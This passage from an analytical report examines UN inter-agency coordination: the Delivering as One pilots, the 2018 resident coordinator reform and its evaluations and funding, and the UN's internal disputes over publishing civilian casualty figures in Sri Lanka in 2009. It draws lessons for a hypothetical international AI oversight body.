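The specialized agencies received 29 per cent of the total, and organisations with no office in the country received 4 per cent. The 4 per cent mattered to governments because it brought in expertise that the UN had not previously offered them. An average of 15 organisations per country drew on the fund, receiving on average less than $1 million a year each.

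All the funds judged proposals by much the same criteria: fit with national priorities and the One Programme, the agency's readiness to carry out the work, cost-effectiveness, and past performance. But in Albania, UNICEF complained that the committee never applied the performance criteria, that it once went 14 months between decisions, and that some donations sat in the fund for more than two years.

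The complaint is more credible because UNICEF did not obviously lose from this. It received 31 per cent of Albania's One Fund, compared with its 24 per cent share of the agencies' whole programme budget. UNDP received 40 per cent of the fund and had 40 per cent of the budget. These totals give no sign that the coordinator favoured UNDP, though they can't show which proposals were better. It looks more as if a committee divided the money roughly by agency size, which is an easy way for agencies to avoid an argument.

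The One Funds' share of the UN's total spending is unknown. After four years of reform, country teams still could not routinely produce one set of accounts. When the evaluators sent a questionnaire to the coordinators' offices in the winter of 2011 to 2012, staff had to collect the figures from each agency by hand. One country had lost its records in a flood, and in at least one case an organisation's staffing information was confidential. The evaluators gave up comparing the funds with the agencies' other money across the pilots, but Albania's office did provide figures, which put its fund at about a quarter of programme money from 2007 to 2011.

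### What the evaluators found

The General Assembly had asked for an independent evaluation. Nine people oversaw it. Seven were chosen from experts nominated by governments, including two from pilot countries. The other two were the chair of the UN Evaluation Group and an inspector from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit. Six UN agencies with an interest in the result, including UNDP and UNICEF, helped pay for the evaluation, as the UN acknowledged in a summary for governments. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and many of the findings are unflattering.

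A team of consultants visited all eight countries and interviewed officials, donors, agency staff and civil society groups. They also used evaluations that seven of the pilot governments had carried out in 2010. They set out how each of the Ones ought to lead to better development, then rated progress on a five-point scale from "very little" to "very strong". "Moderate" meant that the good points somewhat outweighed the bad.

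The evaluators rated national ownership, the extent to which the government directs the UN's work, as "strong". Finance and planning ministries reported having more say and attending fewer meetings. Ministries such as health or education, which had long worked with one UN agency, noticed little change. The rating rests heavily on the views of governments, whose approval is unsurprising because the arrangement gave them more control over money.

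Government ownership could also be a problem for human rights. In the face-matching case, the finance ministry would co-chair the committee that decides whether to fund an alternative to the ministry's own purchase. Such a committee is well suited to choosing between schools and clinics, but it's a bad place to raise an objection to the police.

The pilots made little progress in reducing duplication. Some joint programmes involved ten or more UN organisations and even more national partners, and Viet Nam's plan listed 118 separate outputs. The governing boards of the funds and programmes still insisted on approving a separate document for their own agencies' work in each country, so country teams that had written a single plan for everybody had to write another that partly repeated the first. Some donor governments that championed joint planning in the pilot countries were less keen on it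 when they sat on those boards.

In August 2009 Albania's government offered the UN a building for all its agencies, and the participating agencies signed letters of interest. In July 2011 a task team at headquarters declined to endorse the plan because UNICEF had decided for financial reasons to stay where it was, and the UN lost the building.

The evaluators saw more progress on themes that fell between agencies' mandates, especially gender equality and human rights. The One Funds often paid for this work because agencies were unlikely to put much of their own money into it, even when the government wanted it done. In Albania, the One Fund financed the entire joint gender programme run by UNDP, UNICEF, UNFPA and UN Women, which helped the government implement its first law on domestic violence.

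In Tanzania, a human rights working group received its own budget, and its members drew on their own experience instead of representing their agencies. The UN human rights office had no staff in the country, so the coordinator's office led the group. Four agencies shared the cost of consultations for the government's report to the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine each other's human rights records. Afterwards, foreign embassies asked the UN for advice on human rights more often.

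Rights work gained attention and money, but this only partly meets the test for integration. A joint committee decided to give new money to rights work, which is much easier than letting that work interfere with other projects. The evaluators' main report describes no case in which a human rights finding stopped or altered another agency's project.

It is also unclear how much the pilots achieved for women. Viet Nam's country team listed a 2007 law against domestic violence among its results, but the evaluators could not verify this claim. The pilots probably contributed little to a law passed in their first year.

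Governments and some donors reported fewer meetings and less paperwork in their dealings with the UN, but UN staff in all the pilots reported much heavier workloads. The UN coordinator in Albania had three professional staff in 2006 and six in 2011, with Sweden paying for three of them.

Joint purchasing saved some money. In Tanzania, 45 shared supplier agreements saved up to $500,000 in about three years, though donors had put $6 million into a programme on common services there. In Mozambique, a shared computer network cost about $400,000. The country team expected it to save $157,000 once on equipment and $147,000 a year on internet access, which would recover the cost in under two years. These savings are useful but small compared with the UN's operating costs.

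### Did the pilots cause the changes?

The eight pilot governments volunteered, so they were probably easier to work with than most. Three of them, Pakistan, Mozambique and Tanzania, also had a serving prime minister or former president on the panel that proposed the approach. Such governments were likely to try to make the pilots work and to report success.

The evaluators had almost no data on conditions before 2007, and their terms of reference barred them from studying other countries for comparison. UN teams elsewhere were also adopting some of the same methods, partly by copying the pilots, so even a proper comparison might have understated the pilots' effect.

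The extra money is harder to rule out as an explanation. The evaluators called the One Funds a crucial incentive for agencies to work together, and the One Programmes were less innovative where the fund was small. Most of the cooperation may therefore have come from the $585 million, and a similar sum given on condition of joint work might have produced it without any of the other Ones.

By the end of 2011, another 21 countries had adopted Delivering as One on their own initiative, and 11 of them could draw on the donors' global account. The terms of reference ruled out comparing those 11 with the other ten, which would have helped separate the effect of the money from the effect of the method. The comparison would have been imperfect, since countries that qualified for money may have differed in other ways.

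Donors paid $10.5 million into Albania's joint fund in 2009 but only $2.4 million in 2011, mostly because the country had become richer and was preparing to join the European Union. The country team wrote stricter allocation criteria for the next plan. According to UNICEF, the first allocation meeting of 2012 ignored them on the ground that too little money was left for them to matter. This is one agency's account of one meeting, but it fits the idea that agencies accept joint rules only as long as there is enough joint money to make it worthwhile.

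Despite these doubts, the pooled money clearly brought agencies into programmes together, because in three countries they couldn't get it any other way. Herrera and colleagues drew a similar remedy from their turf-war model, which was to reward agencies only for a joint result. The pooled funds mostly rewarded taking part, which may help to explain why so many agencies joined some programmes. The boards' approval rules also clearly stood in the way of a single plan, since country teams can point to the extra documents they had to write. It is unknown whether people in the pilot countries ended up better off, and the evaluators found it extremely difficult to show that the results differed from those of ordinary UN programmes.

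### Had voluntary cooperation reached its limits?

In *Lessons from Delivering as One* (2012), Silke Weinlich and Urs Zollinger argued that voluntary coordination in the country teams could not go much further. They proposed an arbitrator to settle disputes between agencies, and operational lead agencies that would each take charge of operations for several agencies. Both had worked on the evaluation, Zollinger as one of the consultants and Weinlich as one of two experts who checked its quality, so their reading is informed but not independent of it. The nine overseers came close to the same view, remarking that the approach might better be called "Delivering as if One".

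The pilots offer some evidence on both proposals. The coordinator was already an arbiter of a kind, able to decide when a One Fund committee could not agree. This power covered only the pooled money and was hardly ever used, so the record doesn't show how well it worked. Agencies may have settled their differences because they knew the coordinator could step in, or they may simply have shared out the money and so had nothing to settle. An arbiter for the face-matching case would need authority over earmarked grants too, and could not also be the head of UNDP's office.

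Until 2011, each joint programme in Tanzania had a managing agent, similar to a lead agency, that handled the money for the programme's national partners. The country team dropped the arrangement because the managing agents lacked the tools and authority for the job and spending had slowed. Cape Verde's joint office for four agencies did better. The UN claimed that the office cut operating costs by 12 per cent between 2005 and 2008. The most likely reason Cape Verde did better is that a single representative was in charge of all four agencies, while a managing agent in Tanzania had to rely on its partners' goodwill. The four agencies were also similar, all of them funds or programmes, and a merger with a specialized agency would probably have been harder.

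Having a lead agency handle objections from another portfolio would be risky. If UNDP led work on digital identity, for example, the human rights office would have to persuade the agency whose project it opposed. This is a reason to keep the arbiter separate from the lead agency.

Governments in the pilots were more positive. At a conference in Montevideo in November 2011, they and eleven other governments that had adopted the approach declared that there was "no going back" and that the approach should now be extended. They valued having more control over the UN's work, spending less time on meetings and being able to draw on agencies without a local office. Many other governments had not joined, and some remained opposed.

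Some officials at headquarters also doubted that country teams had done all they could. In 2010 a joint mission from two UN management committees visited three pilots and another country using the approach. It concluded that teams could make many of the changes they wanted under the existing rules. For example, headquarters had been encouraging joint purchasing for a decade, but many country teams had done little about it.

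Both sides may be right, because they were largely talking about different kinds of change. Country teams could still have saved money on fuel and internet contracts without anybody's permission, but however willing they were, they could not merge the boards' approval procedures, rewrite another agency's staff reviews or take control of its earmarked money. To split the face-matching package, UNDP and its donor would have to agree to change the terms of the grant, and the pilots gave coordinators no power to require that.

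## The resident coordinator reform since 2018

During the pilots, other agencies suspected resident coordinators of favouring UNDP, and the coordinators had no say over money outside the pooled fund. The General Assembly dealt with the first problem in 2018 through resolution 72/279, which took the coordinators out of UNDP and made them answerable to the Secretary-General from 1 January 2019. About 130 coordinators now serve 162 countries and territories, so the reform has tested a neutral coordinator for longer and on a far larger scale than the pilots did.

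### What the Assembly changed

The advantage of the old arrangement, as Baly (2026) points out, was that a coordinator who was also UNDP's country chief could use UNDP's money and projects to bring other agencies along. Baly is a UN staff representative and data analyst at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. But the crises in Sri Lanka and Myanmar strengthened the case for separating the two jobs. The separation made coordinators more neutral but took away their use of UNDP's money.

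Resident coordinators and their staff moved into the Secretariat, under a new Development Coordination Office in New York overseen by the Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed. Each coordinator's office has five core functions: planning, economic analysis, data and results, partnerships, and communications.

The Assembly also made the Cooperation Framework the "most important instrument" for planning and carrying out the UN's development work in a country. The country team jointly analyses the country's problems, then agrees with the government on a few broad outcomes for the next several years. Each agency writes its own country programme, which should derive from those outcomes. A joint workplan lists what all the agencies will do, groups of officials track progress on each theme, and the team reports to the government every year.

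In 2019 the agencies agreed on a Management and Accountability Framework, which sets out who answers to whom and includes the rule of dual accountability to agency and coordinator. They updated it in 2021. Also in 2019, donors promised more core and pooled money in the Funding Compact, which they and the agencies updated in 2024.

Several obstacles from the pilot years remained. UNDP, UNICEF, UNFPA and the World Food Programme still need their own governing boards to approve their country programmes, because states rejected Guterres's plan for a single board. Donors can still earmark their contributions as they like. A coordinator cannot move an agency's money or overrule its country head. The reform dealt with the development portfolio and gave coordinators no authority over peace missions or the human rights office.

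### Two evaluations with opposite verdicts

In 2021, two and a half years into the reform, the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services found that coherence among UN programmes at country level had "largely been achieved". Its evaluators used surveys, interviews, observation and documents. Government officials, coordinators and country team members told them that agencies planned together more, dealt with one another more efficiently and duplicated less work. The evaluators attributed much of the improvement to the coordinators' independence and their ability to bring people together. Agencies without an office in the country were still only partly involved.

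Four years later another UN office, the System-Wide Evaluation Office, reached a much gloomier conclusion. The office evaluates UN agencies' joint work, and the heads of the agencies had requested this study. It released a summary in May 2025 (United Nations, *System-wide evaluation on progress*, 2025) and the full report in July (UNSDG System-Wide Evaluation Office, *System-wide evaluation on progress*, 2025). UNSDG is the UN Sustainable Development Group, the 37 UN entities that work on development.

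The evaluators consulted more than 500 people, gathered data in 21 countries, read over 1,000 documents and reanalysed several years of UN surveys. They found that agencies' programmes were broadly in line with the Cooperation Frameworks, but saw little evidence that the frameworks had significantly affected the programmes' content. Joint workplans were often a "mere collation" of activities, in many cases compiled after the agencies had decided on them, and dual accountability was "largely theoretical".

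Both findings can be true, because the two offices asked different questions. OIOS asked whether coordinators had made planning more coherent, and relied heavily on the judgement of people who took part in that planning. The System-Wide Evaluation Office asked whether the shared plan had changed what each agency did. A country team can hold better meetings, write a better analysis and avoid some duplication while every agency continues the projects it would have run anyway.

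Surveys can't easily show whether agencies derive their programmes from the framework. Large majorities of country team members told UN surveyors that their programmes derived from it or were aligned with it. The 2025 evaluators would also have reported success if they had relied on such answers, but they became sceptical when they examined how agencies showed that a programme derived from the framework.

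Timing also mattered, because country teams introduced the new frameworks between 2020 and 2025. When OIOS evaluated the reform, its main instrument was new in some countries and missing in others. OIOS also measured improvement on the old system, while the 2025 evaluators measured how far the reform was from what the Assembly had asked for. Governments still compare the reform with the old system, and most see improvement. In 2025, 93 per cent of them reported that coordinators gave stronger leadership than before the reform, up from 65 per cent in 2019. The share reporting less duplication rose from 56 to 88 per cent, and the share reporting greater impartiality from 59 to 92 per cent. These figures come from UNSDG's *Report of the Chair of the United Nations Sustainable Development Group* (2026), an annual account of the coordinators' work by the officials who run it.

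The 2025 study is the stronger evidence on whether agencies changed what they did. Evaluation staff from UNDP, UNICEF, the World Food Programme and the UN drugs and crime office helped manage it, and their employers had little to gain from its conclusions. However, one of its advisers, Hendra, had worked on the 2017 proposals and might be expected to defend them. The evaluators also had no similar countries without the reform to use as a comparison, and they did not try to find out whether people's lives had improved.

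### How a programme comes to derive from a framework

Under the agencies' guidance, an agency shows that its programme derives from the Cooperation Framework by copying the wording of one of the framework's outcomes into its own programme document. The coordinator then confirms this. The outcomes are so broad that almost any programme fits one of them.

Suppose the framework in the face-matching case includes this outcome: "By 2030, more people, especially the most vulnerable, benefit from effective and accountable public institutions." UNDP can copy the sentence into its proposal to buy the whole package, since widows are vulnerable and the welfare office is a public institution. The human rights office can copy it into a project to stop the police using the register, since the police are supposed to be accountable. Both projects then derive from the framework and go into the joint workplan,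 but a donor reading the plan could not tell that one project is meant to prevent part of the other.

The agencies have good reason to keep the outcomes vague, because a broad framework leaves room for every agency's mandate and for whatever a donor or minister may ask for next year. Narrowing it would mean telling some agencies that their work was not a priority, and nobody in a country team can do that to a colleague who reports to a different headquarters.

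The same problem undermined efforts to match the country team's staff to the plan. Teams had to review which agencies and experts the country needed. But regional offices and headquarters decide where to post people, usually at a different time of year from the reviews, and the officials who carried out the reviews had an interest in keeping their own posts. The reviews brought more agencies with no office in the country into the teams but led to no workable plans.

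The evaluators found that joint work went beyond paperwork in some countries, where agencies' programmes came closer together. This often happened where the coordinator and the team had departed from the prescribed procedure and worked out their own. People there usually credited the skills of the individuals involved, but a design for an AI body can't assume that the right person will be in post when a dangerous purchase comes up.

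### Why the agencies carried on as before

The evaluators identified several causes, mostly from interviews and documents. They didn't try to measure how much each one contributed.

The first is that agency staff are still rewarded for raising money for their own agency, raising its profile and claiming results for it, and many of them regard joint work as an extra. Agencies' headquarters and regional offices were less committed to the reform than their country offices were. Smaller agencies, and those without a country office, were keener because the reform gave them access to discussions they had previously been excluded from. Weak players in the laboratory game about turf wars were also willing to share.

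Agencies also compete for grants. Very few donors use the Cooperation Framework to decide what to fund, and most negotiate with one agency at a time. Many country teams don't know in real time what their members are planning or which donors they are approaching. The human rights office might therefore hear of the $30 million offer to UNDP only after UNDP had accepted it. Pooled funds encourage agencies to work together, but many interviewees thought the sums too small for the paperwork involved. UNSDG reports that pooled funding in 47 countries then fell by nearly 60 per cent in 2025.

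Agencies' boards tend to ask what their own agency has achieved, because that is what they oversee. The evaluators concluded that member states had not done enough to hold agencies to the reform. Each agency must also meet its own board's timetable for approving country programmes, which often clashes with the government's timetable for signing the framework. Disputes over these dates, and over the coordinator's confirmation that a programme derives from the framework, have caused a good deal of friction.

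The last cause is that the rules are weak. The agencies negotiated the Management and Accountability Framework among themselves and left it vague where they disagreed, such as on how far a coordinator may question an agency's programme. Nobody can enforce it. Each agency decides its country head's budget, contract and next posting, while the coordinator can only offer an opinion. In practice most country heads have one boss, so the Indian evidence on officers with several bosses has little bearing on them.

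MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, also cites studies that attribute some of the reform's shortfall to badly aligned financial incentives. This only partly confirms the 2025 evaluation, because a MOPAN official sat on its advisory group.

Cooperation Frameworks follow national priorities, and some of the people consulted saw this as a possible obstacle to work on human rights and other international standards, which is the most worrying finding for an AI body. In the face-matching case, the government's priority is to buy the system. A coordinator who needs the government to sign the whole framework has a strong reason to handle the human rights objection quietly.

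### What the agencies agreed to change

UNSDG's *Management Response* (2025), dated 2 December, records that the agencies as a group accepted most of the evaluation. Each agency also had to respond individually to several of the recommendations, and those responses show what the agencies were willing to give up.

| Recommendation | Accepted | Partly accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share services such as purchasing, personnel and finance | 27 | 5 | 2 |
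| Align global strategic plans with the reform | 25 | 7 | 2 |
| Put the reform's aims into staff performance systems | 19 | 12 | 3 |
| Share workplans and fundraising plans with the country team | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Let the coordinator contribute to country heads' appraisals | 16 | 14 | 4 |

(For staff performance systems, the response gives a total of 14 partial acceptances but names 12 agencies, and the table counts the names.)

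Agencies' support falls as the proposals get closer to control over people and money. UNDP, UNICEF and the World Health Organization (WHO) only partly accepted a role for the coordinator in appraisals, and WHO refused to put the reform's aims into its staff performance systems. Size doesn't fully explain this resistance, since the World Food Programme, one of the largest agencies, accepted both proposals. The UN's humanitarian coordination office refused every item in the table because it does no development work.

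The human rights office accepted the coordinator's role in appraisals but only partly agreed to share its workplans. It may have had good reason, since a plan showing where its staff intend to interview torture victims could endanger the victims if it reached the government. An AI body would have the same problem with reports of security flaws, so it would need a way to share its conclusions without revealing their sources.

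The group also promised regular talks between coordinators and senior agency managers about which staff a country needs. The talks will serve as "an input" to each agency's final decision. Under this report's definitions, this is coordination because each agency still decides alone.

The evaluators' proposal that the joint workplan stop listing everything and concentrate on a few joint responses to the country's most important problems could do more. Mayntz and Scharpf's work on German ministries supports this approach, since officials can search for the best combined solution in only a handful of cases. The agencies agreed to consider the proposal in a review of the guidance, with their heads choosing among the options. Most of the promised changes are due at the end of 2026.

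The recommendations on earmarking and governing boards went to the member states, so no agency had to answer them.

### Advice from the other two portfolios

The coordinator's five core functions include neither security nor human rights. The coordinator gets advice on both mainly from specialists whom other UN bodies place in the coordinator's office. A joint programme of UNDP and the UN's political department provides peace and development advisers, and the human rights office provides human rights advisers. The number of international peace and development advisers halved in 2025, and the number of countries with a human rights adviser fell from 42 to 36, according to a shorter version of the annual report, UNSDG's *Report of the Chair of the UN Sustainable Development Group* (2026). Temporary local funding pays for several of the remaining advisers.

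These adviser posts come closest, within the reform, to a channel between the portfolios. If the country in the face-matching case had such an adviser, the coordinator would probably hear about the error rates on minority faces early enough to raise them with UNDP. Because the posts depend on voluntary funding, a coordinator's office can lose its adviser even if no one has decided that human rights matter less.

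OIOS has also examined how well coordinators' offices support policy advice to governments. Baly quotes it as calling the offices' economists "critical enablers of joined-up analysis" and reporting severe consequences where an office had none. Governments rate this part of the coordinators' work lower than their leadership. In 2025, 66 to 72 per cent of governments rated coordinators as effective in helping with laws, policies and public institutions, but only 56 per cent rated them as effective in helping to find finance.

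In countries with conflicts or humanitarian emergencies, the same person often holds several posts. UNSDG counts 28 such countries. In 19 of them the resident coordinator also leads humanitarian aid, and in the other nine the coordinator does both jobs and is a deputy head of the UN's peace mission. A coordinator with all three posts deals with both security and development, and would routinely hear the mediators' warning about rebel fighters' facial data. But the extra posts don't extend the coordinator's authority over UNDP's grant, so the coordinator would still have to ask UNDP to act on the warning.

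The arrangement is also fragile because a peace mission pays half the cost of its shared leadership post, and the coordinator system has to pay all of it when the mission closes. This happened in Mali, Sudan and Iraq after the UN withdrew its missions, when the coordinators' offices there had more to do.

### Who pays the coordinators

When the Assembly approved the new system, it did not want to pay for it through membership dues. In November 2018 its budget committee approved only $13.57 million from the regular budget for 2019 (IISD, 2018). That was the Secretariat's share of the agencies' joint contribution, which doubled to $77.5 million. The rest was to come from voluntary contributions and a 1 per cent levy on tightly earmarked grants.

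The system has never had as much as it was meant to have. In 2025 it needed $281.8 million and received $236.1 million.

| Source | 2025 income ($ million) | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from UN agencies | 79.4 | 34% |
| Voluntary contributions from states | 57.1 | 24% |
| Regular budget, by special permission | 53.0 | 22% |
| 1 per cent levy on earmarked grants | 46.6 | 20% |

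Voluntary contributions fell by $30.8 million in one year, to their lowest level since the reform, and five long-standing donors gave nothing. Only 64 per cent of coordinators' offices had all their core professional staff, though this was up from 33 per cent in 2024, partly because of the regular-budget money.

The levy raises money only when donors earmark their grants tightly, so the coordinators' income would fall if donors kept their Funding Compact promises to earmark less. It also covers only a small part of earmarked funding. At 1 per cent, the $46.6 million raised corresponds to about $4.7 billion in grants, while the whole UN system received $41.4 billion in earmarked money in 2024. This is partly because the levy applies only to some development grants, but UNSDG also complains of poor compliance and high administrative costs.

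A third of the resident coordinators' funding comes from the agencies they are supposed to coordinate. No evaluation has shown that this makes coordinators timid, and the agencies' payments have been more reliable than the states' voluntary ones. But funding from the agencies would be a bad way to pay an arbiter, because an official who rules on whether UNDP may accept a grant should not get much of their funding from UNDP.

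Guterres has twice tried to move the resident coordinator system onto assessed contributions. In a January 2024 report, he proposed replacing the voluntary contributions with regular-budget money while keeping the levy and the agencies' share. The General Assembly did not agree, but in resolution 79/258 it let him spend up to $53 million from assessed funds in 2025 as an exception, and it later allowed the same for 2026. It also asked him for a fuller report, including a review of each coordinator's office, for the session that opened in September 2026.

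*ООН представила проект реформирования системы координаторов-резидентов* (2026), an August report by the Russian news agency RAPSI, describes the new plan. The regular budget's share of funding would rise from 28 to 70 per cent, and the coordinators would get their own section of that budget, with an additional $167.3 million for 2027. RAPSI doesn't give the total behind these percentages. The $53 million from the regular budget is only 22 per cent of the system's 2025 income, but adding the Secretariat's $13.57 million share of the agencies' contribution brings it to 28 per cent, though the match could be a coincidence. If the 2027 share is calculated the same way, and the $167.3 million replaces the $53 million, 70 per cent implies a total of about $258 million, which is more than the system received in 2025 but less than its stated needs.

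The request comes at a bad time because the proposed UN budget is shrinking. Guterres presented a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion to the Assembly's budget committee on 13 October, $40.8 million less than the year before, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). The coordinators' $167.3 million is about four times that saving. There was no public sign of a decision by early December, but states usually settle the budget in the last days of the year.

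Regular-budget money would make coordinators independent of both the agencies and a few generous donors, Germany by far the largest. It wouldn't guarantee cash, because coordinators paid from dues would share in every shortage when states pay late. It also wouldn't give coordinators anything to offer an agency in return for changing a project. The $281.8 million pays for offices and staff, while UNDP's donor in the face-matching case is offering $30 million for a single purchase.

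### The quarrel over the 2026 restructuring

The Development Coordination Office began to reorganise the coordinators' offices in 2026, before the Assembly had considered the report it had requested. UNSDG describes the plan as a "recalibration" within the existing budget that would fit each office's staff to its country, employ a larger share of national staff and strengthen economic analysis. Deputy Secretary-General Mohammed defended the plan to member states in April, telling them that the Development Coordination Office had followed through on the Assembly's requests (UN Development Coordination Office, *'These Results are Tangible'*).

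Staff critics dispute almost all of this. Baly (2026), in *A Rushed Restructuring May Make Things Worse*, reports that the plan presented to staff in June had three standard types of office, one of which would serve 101 countries, so Brazil and Malawi would have the same basic template. Many posts for economists and data specialists would be downgraded or given to national staff on lower grades, while the poorest and landlocked countries would keep an international economist in a more junior post. According to Baly's later article, by September the office was advertising jobs that people still held. Economists from the offices had written to the staff unions with similar complaints.

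Baly is not a neutral witness, since staff representatives exist to protect jobs and the coordinators' economists speak for UNCTAD in countries where it has no office. Some change was also unavoidable, because the system spent $247 million in 2025, more than it received. But the criticism about procedure is strong. The Assembly had asked for an office-by-office review tailored to each country, and three templates are a poor substitute, even if they vary a little with a country's income. Once new staff are in post, it will also be expensive for the Assembly to choose something else.

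The downgrading of analysts matters more in a resident coordinator's office than it would in an agency with money. Baly (2026) argues in *Will Changes to the UN Resident Coordinator System Damage the Development Pillar* that coordinators have no funds to get agencies to work together, so they have to rely on persuasion and their office's analysis. Baly reports that when staff asked how the lost expertise would be replaced, they were told that other UN bodies could send experts for a few days or that people could use AI. Either might do for a routine economic forecast. In the face-matching case, somebody has to notice that one police search would produce about eighty false matches, find out whether the supplier will sell the welfare function separately, and convince UNDP's director of both before the donor's offer expires. A visiting expert could calculate the number of false matches in an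 afternoon, but only if someone in the coordinator's office knew enough to ask.

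## Sri Lanka and Myanmar: when security, development and rights advice conflicted

Resident coordinators have had to rely on persuasion even in disputes about mass killing. In Sri Lanka in 2009, and in Myanmar in the years before 2017, UN offices disagreed about how to deal with a government whose army endangered its own civilians. Nobody below the Secretary-General had the job of settling the disagreement. The UN later commissioned a review of each case.

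### What UN staff in Sri Lanka knew

By 2008 Sri Lanka's government was close to defeating the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), an armed group that had fought for a separate state since the late 1970s. In September the government told the UN that it could no longer guarantee the safety of staff in the Wanni, the last region the LTTE held. The UN withdrew its international staff within three weeks, although the main threat to them was the government's shelling, while the Red Cross stayed. Over the following months the LTTE stopped civilians from leaving and shot some who tried. The army shelled an ever smaller area, including "no-fire zones" where it had told civilians to shelter.

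The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel* (2012) is the fullest account of what the UN did next. Charles Petrie, a former UN official, led the four-member panel, which read about 7,000 documents, including internal emails and minutes of closed meetings.

In January 2009 fighting trapped a UN food convoy in the Wanni for two weeks. Two international staff who had volunteered to stay with it returned to Colombo with first-hand evidence that shells were killing civilians, but the UN had no procedure for using such evidence. A few staff members therefore began counting casualties on their own initiative, with the coordinator's support. They included a death or injury only when three independent sources confirmed it, so their totals were almost certainly too low.

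They counted more than 1,000 deaths in the 17 days up to 5 February. By 2 March the total was 2,683 dead and 7,241 injured, two thirds of them inside the newest no-fire zone. According to the records, government fire caused a large majority of the casualties. The count reached nearly 8,000 deaths by late April, when shelling made further checks impossible, according to the HuffPost UK opinion article *What If the UN Had Spoken Out on Sri Lanka?* The final toll is still disputed. A UN expert panel cited credible estimates of up to 40,000 civilian deaths, while some government sources put the number well below 10,000.

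### Who argued against publishing the figures

The coordinator gave the government the first casualty figures in a private letter on 7 February. He wrote that casualties were rising "despite the best efforts", stressed the LTTE's "grave responsibility", and promised not to publish the details for the time being. On 9 March he and some of the country team gave foreign diplomats the totals but left out a table showing that government fire had reportedly caused most of the casualties.

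The UN human rights office wanted to publish casualty numbers, and its plan came before the Policy Committee, then the Secretariat's most senior decision-making body, on 12 March. The UN blacked out much of this discussion in the published report, but anyone could recover the words by copying and pasting them, as One Island Two Nations' *The UN internal "Petrie" report into Sri Lanka* (2012) pointed out. The hidden text, also reproduced in TamilNet's *Blacked-out Portions of Charles Petrie's Report* (2015), records that the coordinator and several heads of department would not stand by the numbers because the data were "not verified".

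The next day the coordinator, the UN's humanitarian chief, and the Secretary-General's chief of staff wrote to the human rights office asking it to tone down its statement. The chief of staff warned of "very serious political and legal repercussions for the rest of us" and objected to placing the government on the same footing as the LTTE. The humanitarian chief saw value in speaking out but feared that the government would react badly. The political affairs department supported the statement, so the disagreement was not simply between security and human rights officials.

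The human rights chief issued the statement on 14 March without changing its substance. It reported more than 2,800 civilian deaths and said that both sides might have committed war crimes. It was the only public UN statement in the war's final stages to accuse both sides in this way.

The officials who favoured restraint made a serious argument that public criticism would end the UN's chance to bring in food, negotiate a pause in the fighting and reach people who had escaped. Nearly 280,000 people ended up in army-run camps, where they badly needed help. But the UN's food convoys by road had already stopped in January, and despite its restraint the UN got neither the pause nor free access to the camps. Nobody can know whether the government would have cut off the little access that remained if more of the UN had spoken up.

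Their argument about verification was much weaker. The UN panel found that UN staff had checked the government's attacks to the same standard as the LTTE's abuses, which the UN repeatedly condemned. Some officials also called it "political" to ask how many civilians were dying and who was killing them, and used the word to keep these questions out of UN reporting. The panel concluded that officials seemed to call an issue political when raising it would annoy the government.

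Early in 2009 the coordinator also excluded his own human rights adviser from key meetings and from letters to the government about violations. The 2018 reform relies on such advisers to bring human rights findings to coordinators. The Sri Lankan case shows that they achieve little if the coordinator is free to ignore them.

The government used the UN's internal doubts to its advantage. In late March it quoted the coordinator as saying he could not confirm the human rights office's figures, and declared that the UN system did not support them. The UN's website in Sri Lanka then carried a statement that the humanitarian chief thought the figures could not be fully assessed. In late April, satellite images analysed by a UN research institute became public and confirmed that heavy shelling was continuing. The coordinator called the analysis "partial and provisional" in a letter to a minister,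 and the government published the letter.

### How the cautious view prevailed

The coordinator in Sri Lanka led the country team, ran UNDP's office, coordinated humanitarian aid and was responsible for staff security. He held a D1 post, the lower of the UN's two director grades. He reported through UNDP, but neither UNDP nor the UN's development coordination office thought it was responsible for guiding him on violations of the laws of war. He had to brief several headquarters offices separately, and their instructions overlapped but did not address the hardest questions.

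It was no clearer who was in charge at UN headquarters in New York. The lead passed from a political affairs official to the Secretary-General's chief of staff in 2008, while the humanitarian chief was the most visible figure. The human rights office had no direct role in overseeing the UN's work in Sri Lanka or in briefing the Security Council. The Policy Committee discussed Sri Lanka once in the last nine months of the war. Officials made many decisions in informal meetings and kept few records.

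Clearances also caused delay. In January 2009 several UN departments and agencies were preparing a joint letter to the government about protecting civilians. By the time the draft had circulated to all the offices, the situation had changed and the letter needed rewriting.

No official had to choose between the two approaches, so each office followed its own. The officials who favoured restraint controlled the talks with the government and most of the UN's briefings to diplomats, while the human rights office controlled little more than its own press statements. On 27 February the humanitarian chief told Security Council members that "dozens of people per day at least" were dying. This was accurate, since the staff had recorded 2,683 deaths over 42 days, or about 64 a day. But he left out the total, the no-fire zones and the evidence that most of the shells came from the army. Some Council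 members complained that the Secretariat told them almost nothing about violations, and they turned to reports by Human Rights Watch and other campaign groups.

The panel recommended making one senior official responsible for each crisis and replacing several headquarters mechanisms with one. In March 2009 that official would probably have been the chief of staff or the humanitarian chief, and most of the Policy Committee agreed with them. If that official had also had the power to decide for the whole UN, he might have stopped the human rights chief from issuing the only public statement of what the staff had found. She could publish it because nobody in New York could order her not to.

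An official who decides what the UN does about a finding should therefore not also control whether the finding is published. In the face-matching case, one person could rule on UNDP's grant while the human rights office remained free to report the error rates. This fits the panel's own proposals that the human rights office lead the monitoring and presentation of violations, and that other agencies regularly ask it about serious concerns in the countries where they work.

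The panel was reviewing its own employer, and the UN's handling of the report gives some reason for suspicion. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN slams its own response to Sri Lanka's civil war* reported that the UN removed the executive summary before publication. But the published text is harsh and quotes many internal emails, so the panel can't have gone easy on senior officials. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the allegations against the government "unsubstantiated, erroneous and replete with conjecture and bias". That dispute is mostly about what the army did, and the evidence about what UN officials wrote to each other is much harder to contest.

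### Human Rights up Front

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon first appointed a senior team to consider the recommendations, as UN News' *Following report on activities in Sri Lanka war* recorded. The outcome, in late 2013, was an initiative called Human Rights up Front. Its action plan had six parts:

1. Teach all staff what the UN's human rights duties require of them.
2. Give member states candid information about people at risk of serious violations.
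3. Agree on one strategy in each country and use the whole UN's resources for it.
4. Act early and together at headquarters.
5. Improve the analysis behind the UN's human rights work.
6. Build a common system for information about violations.

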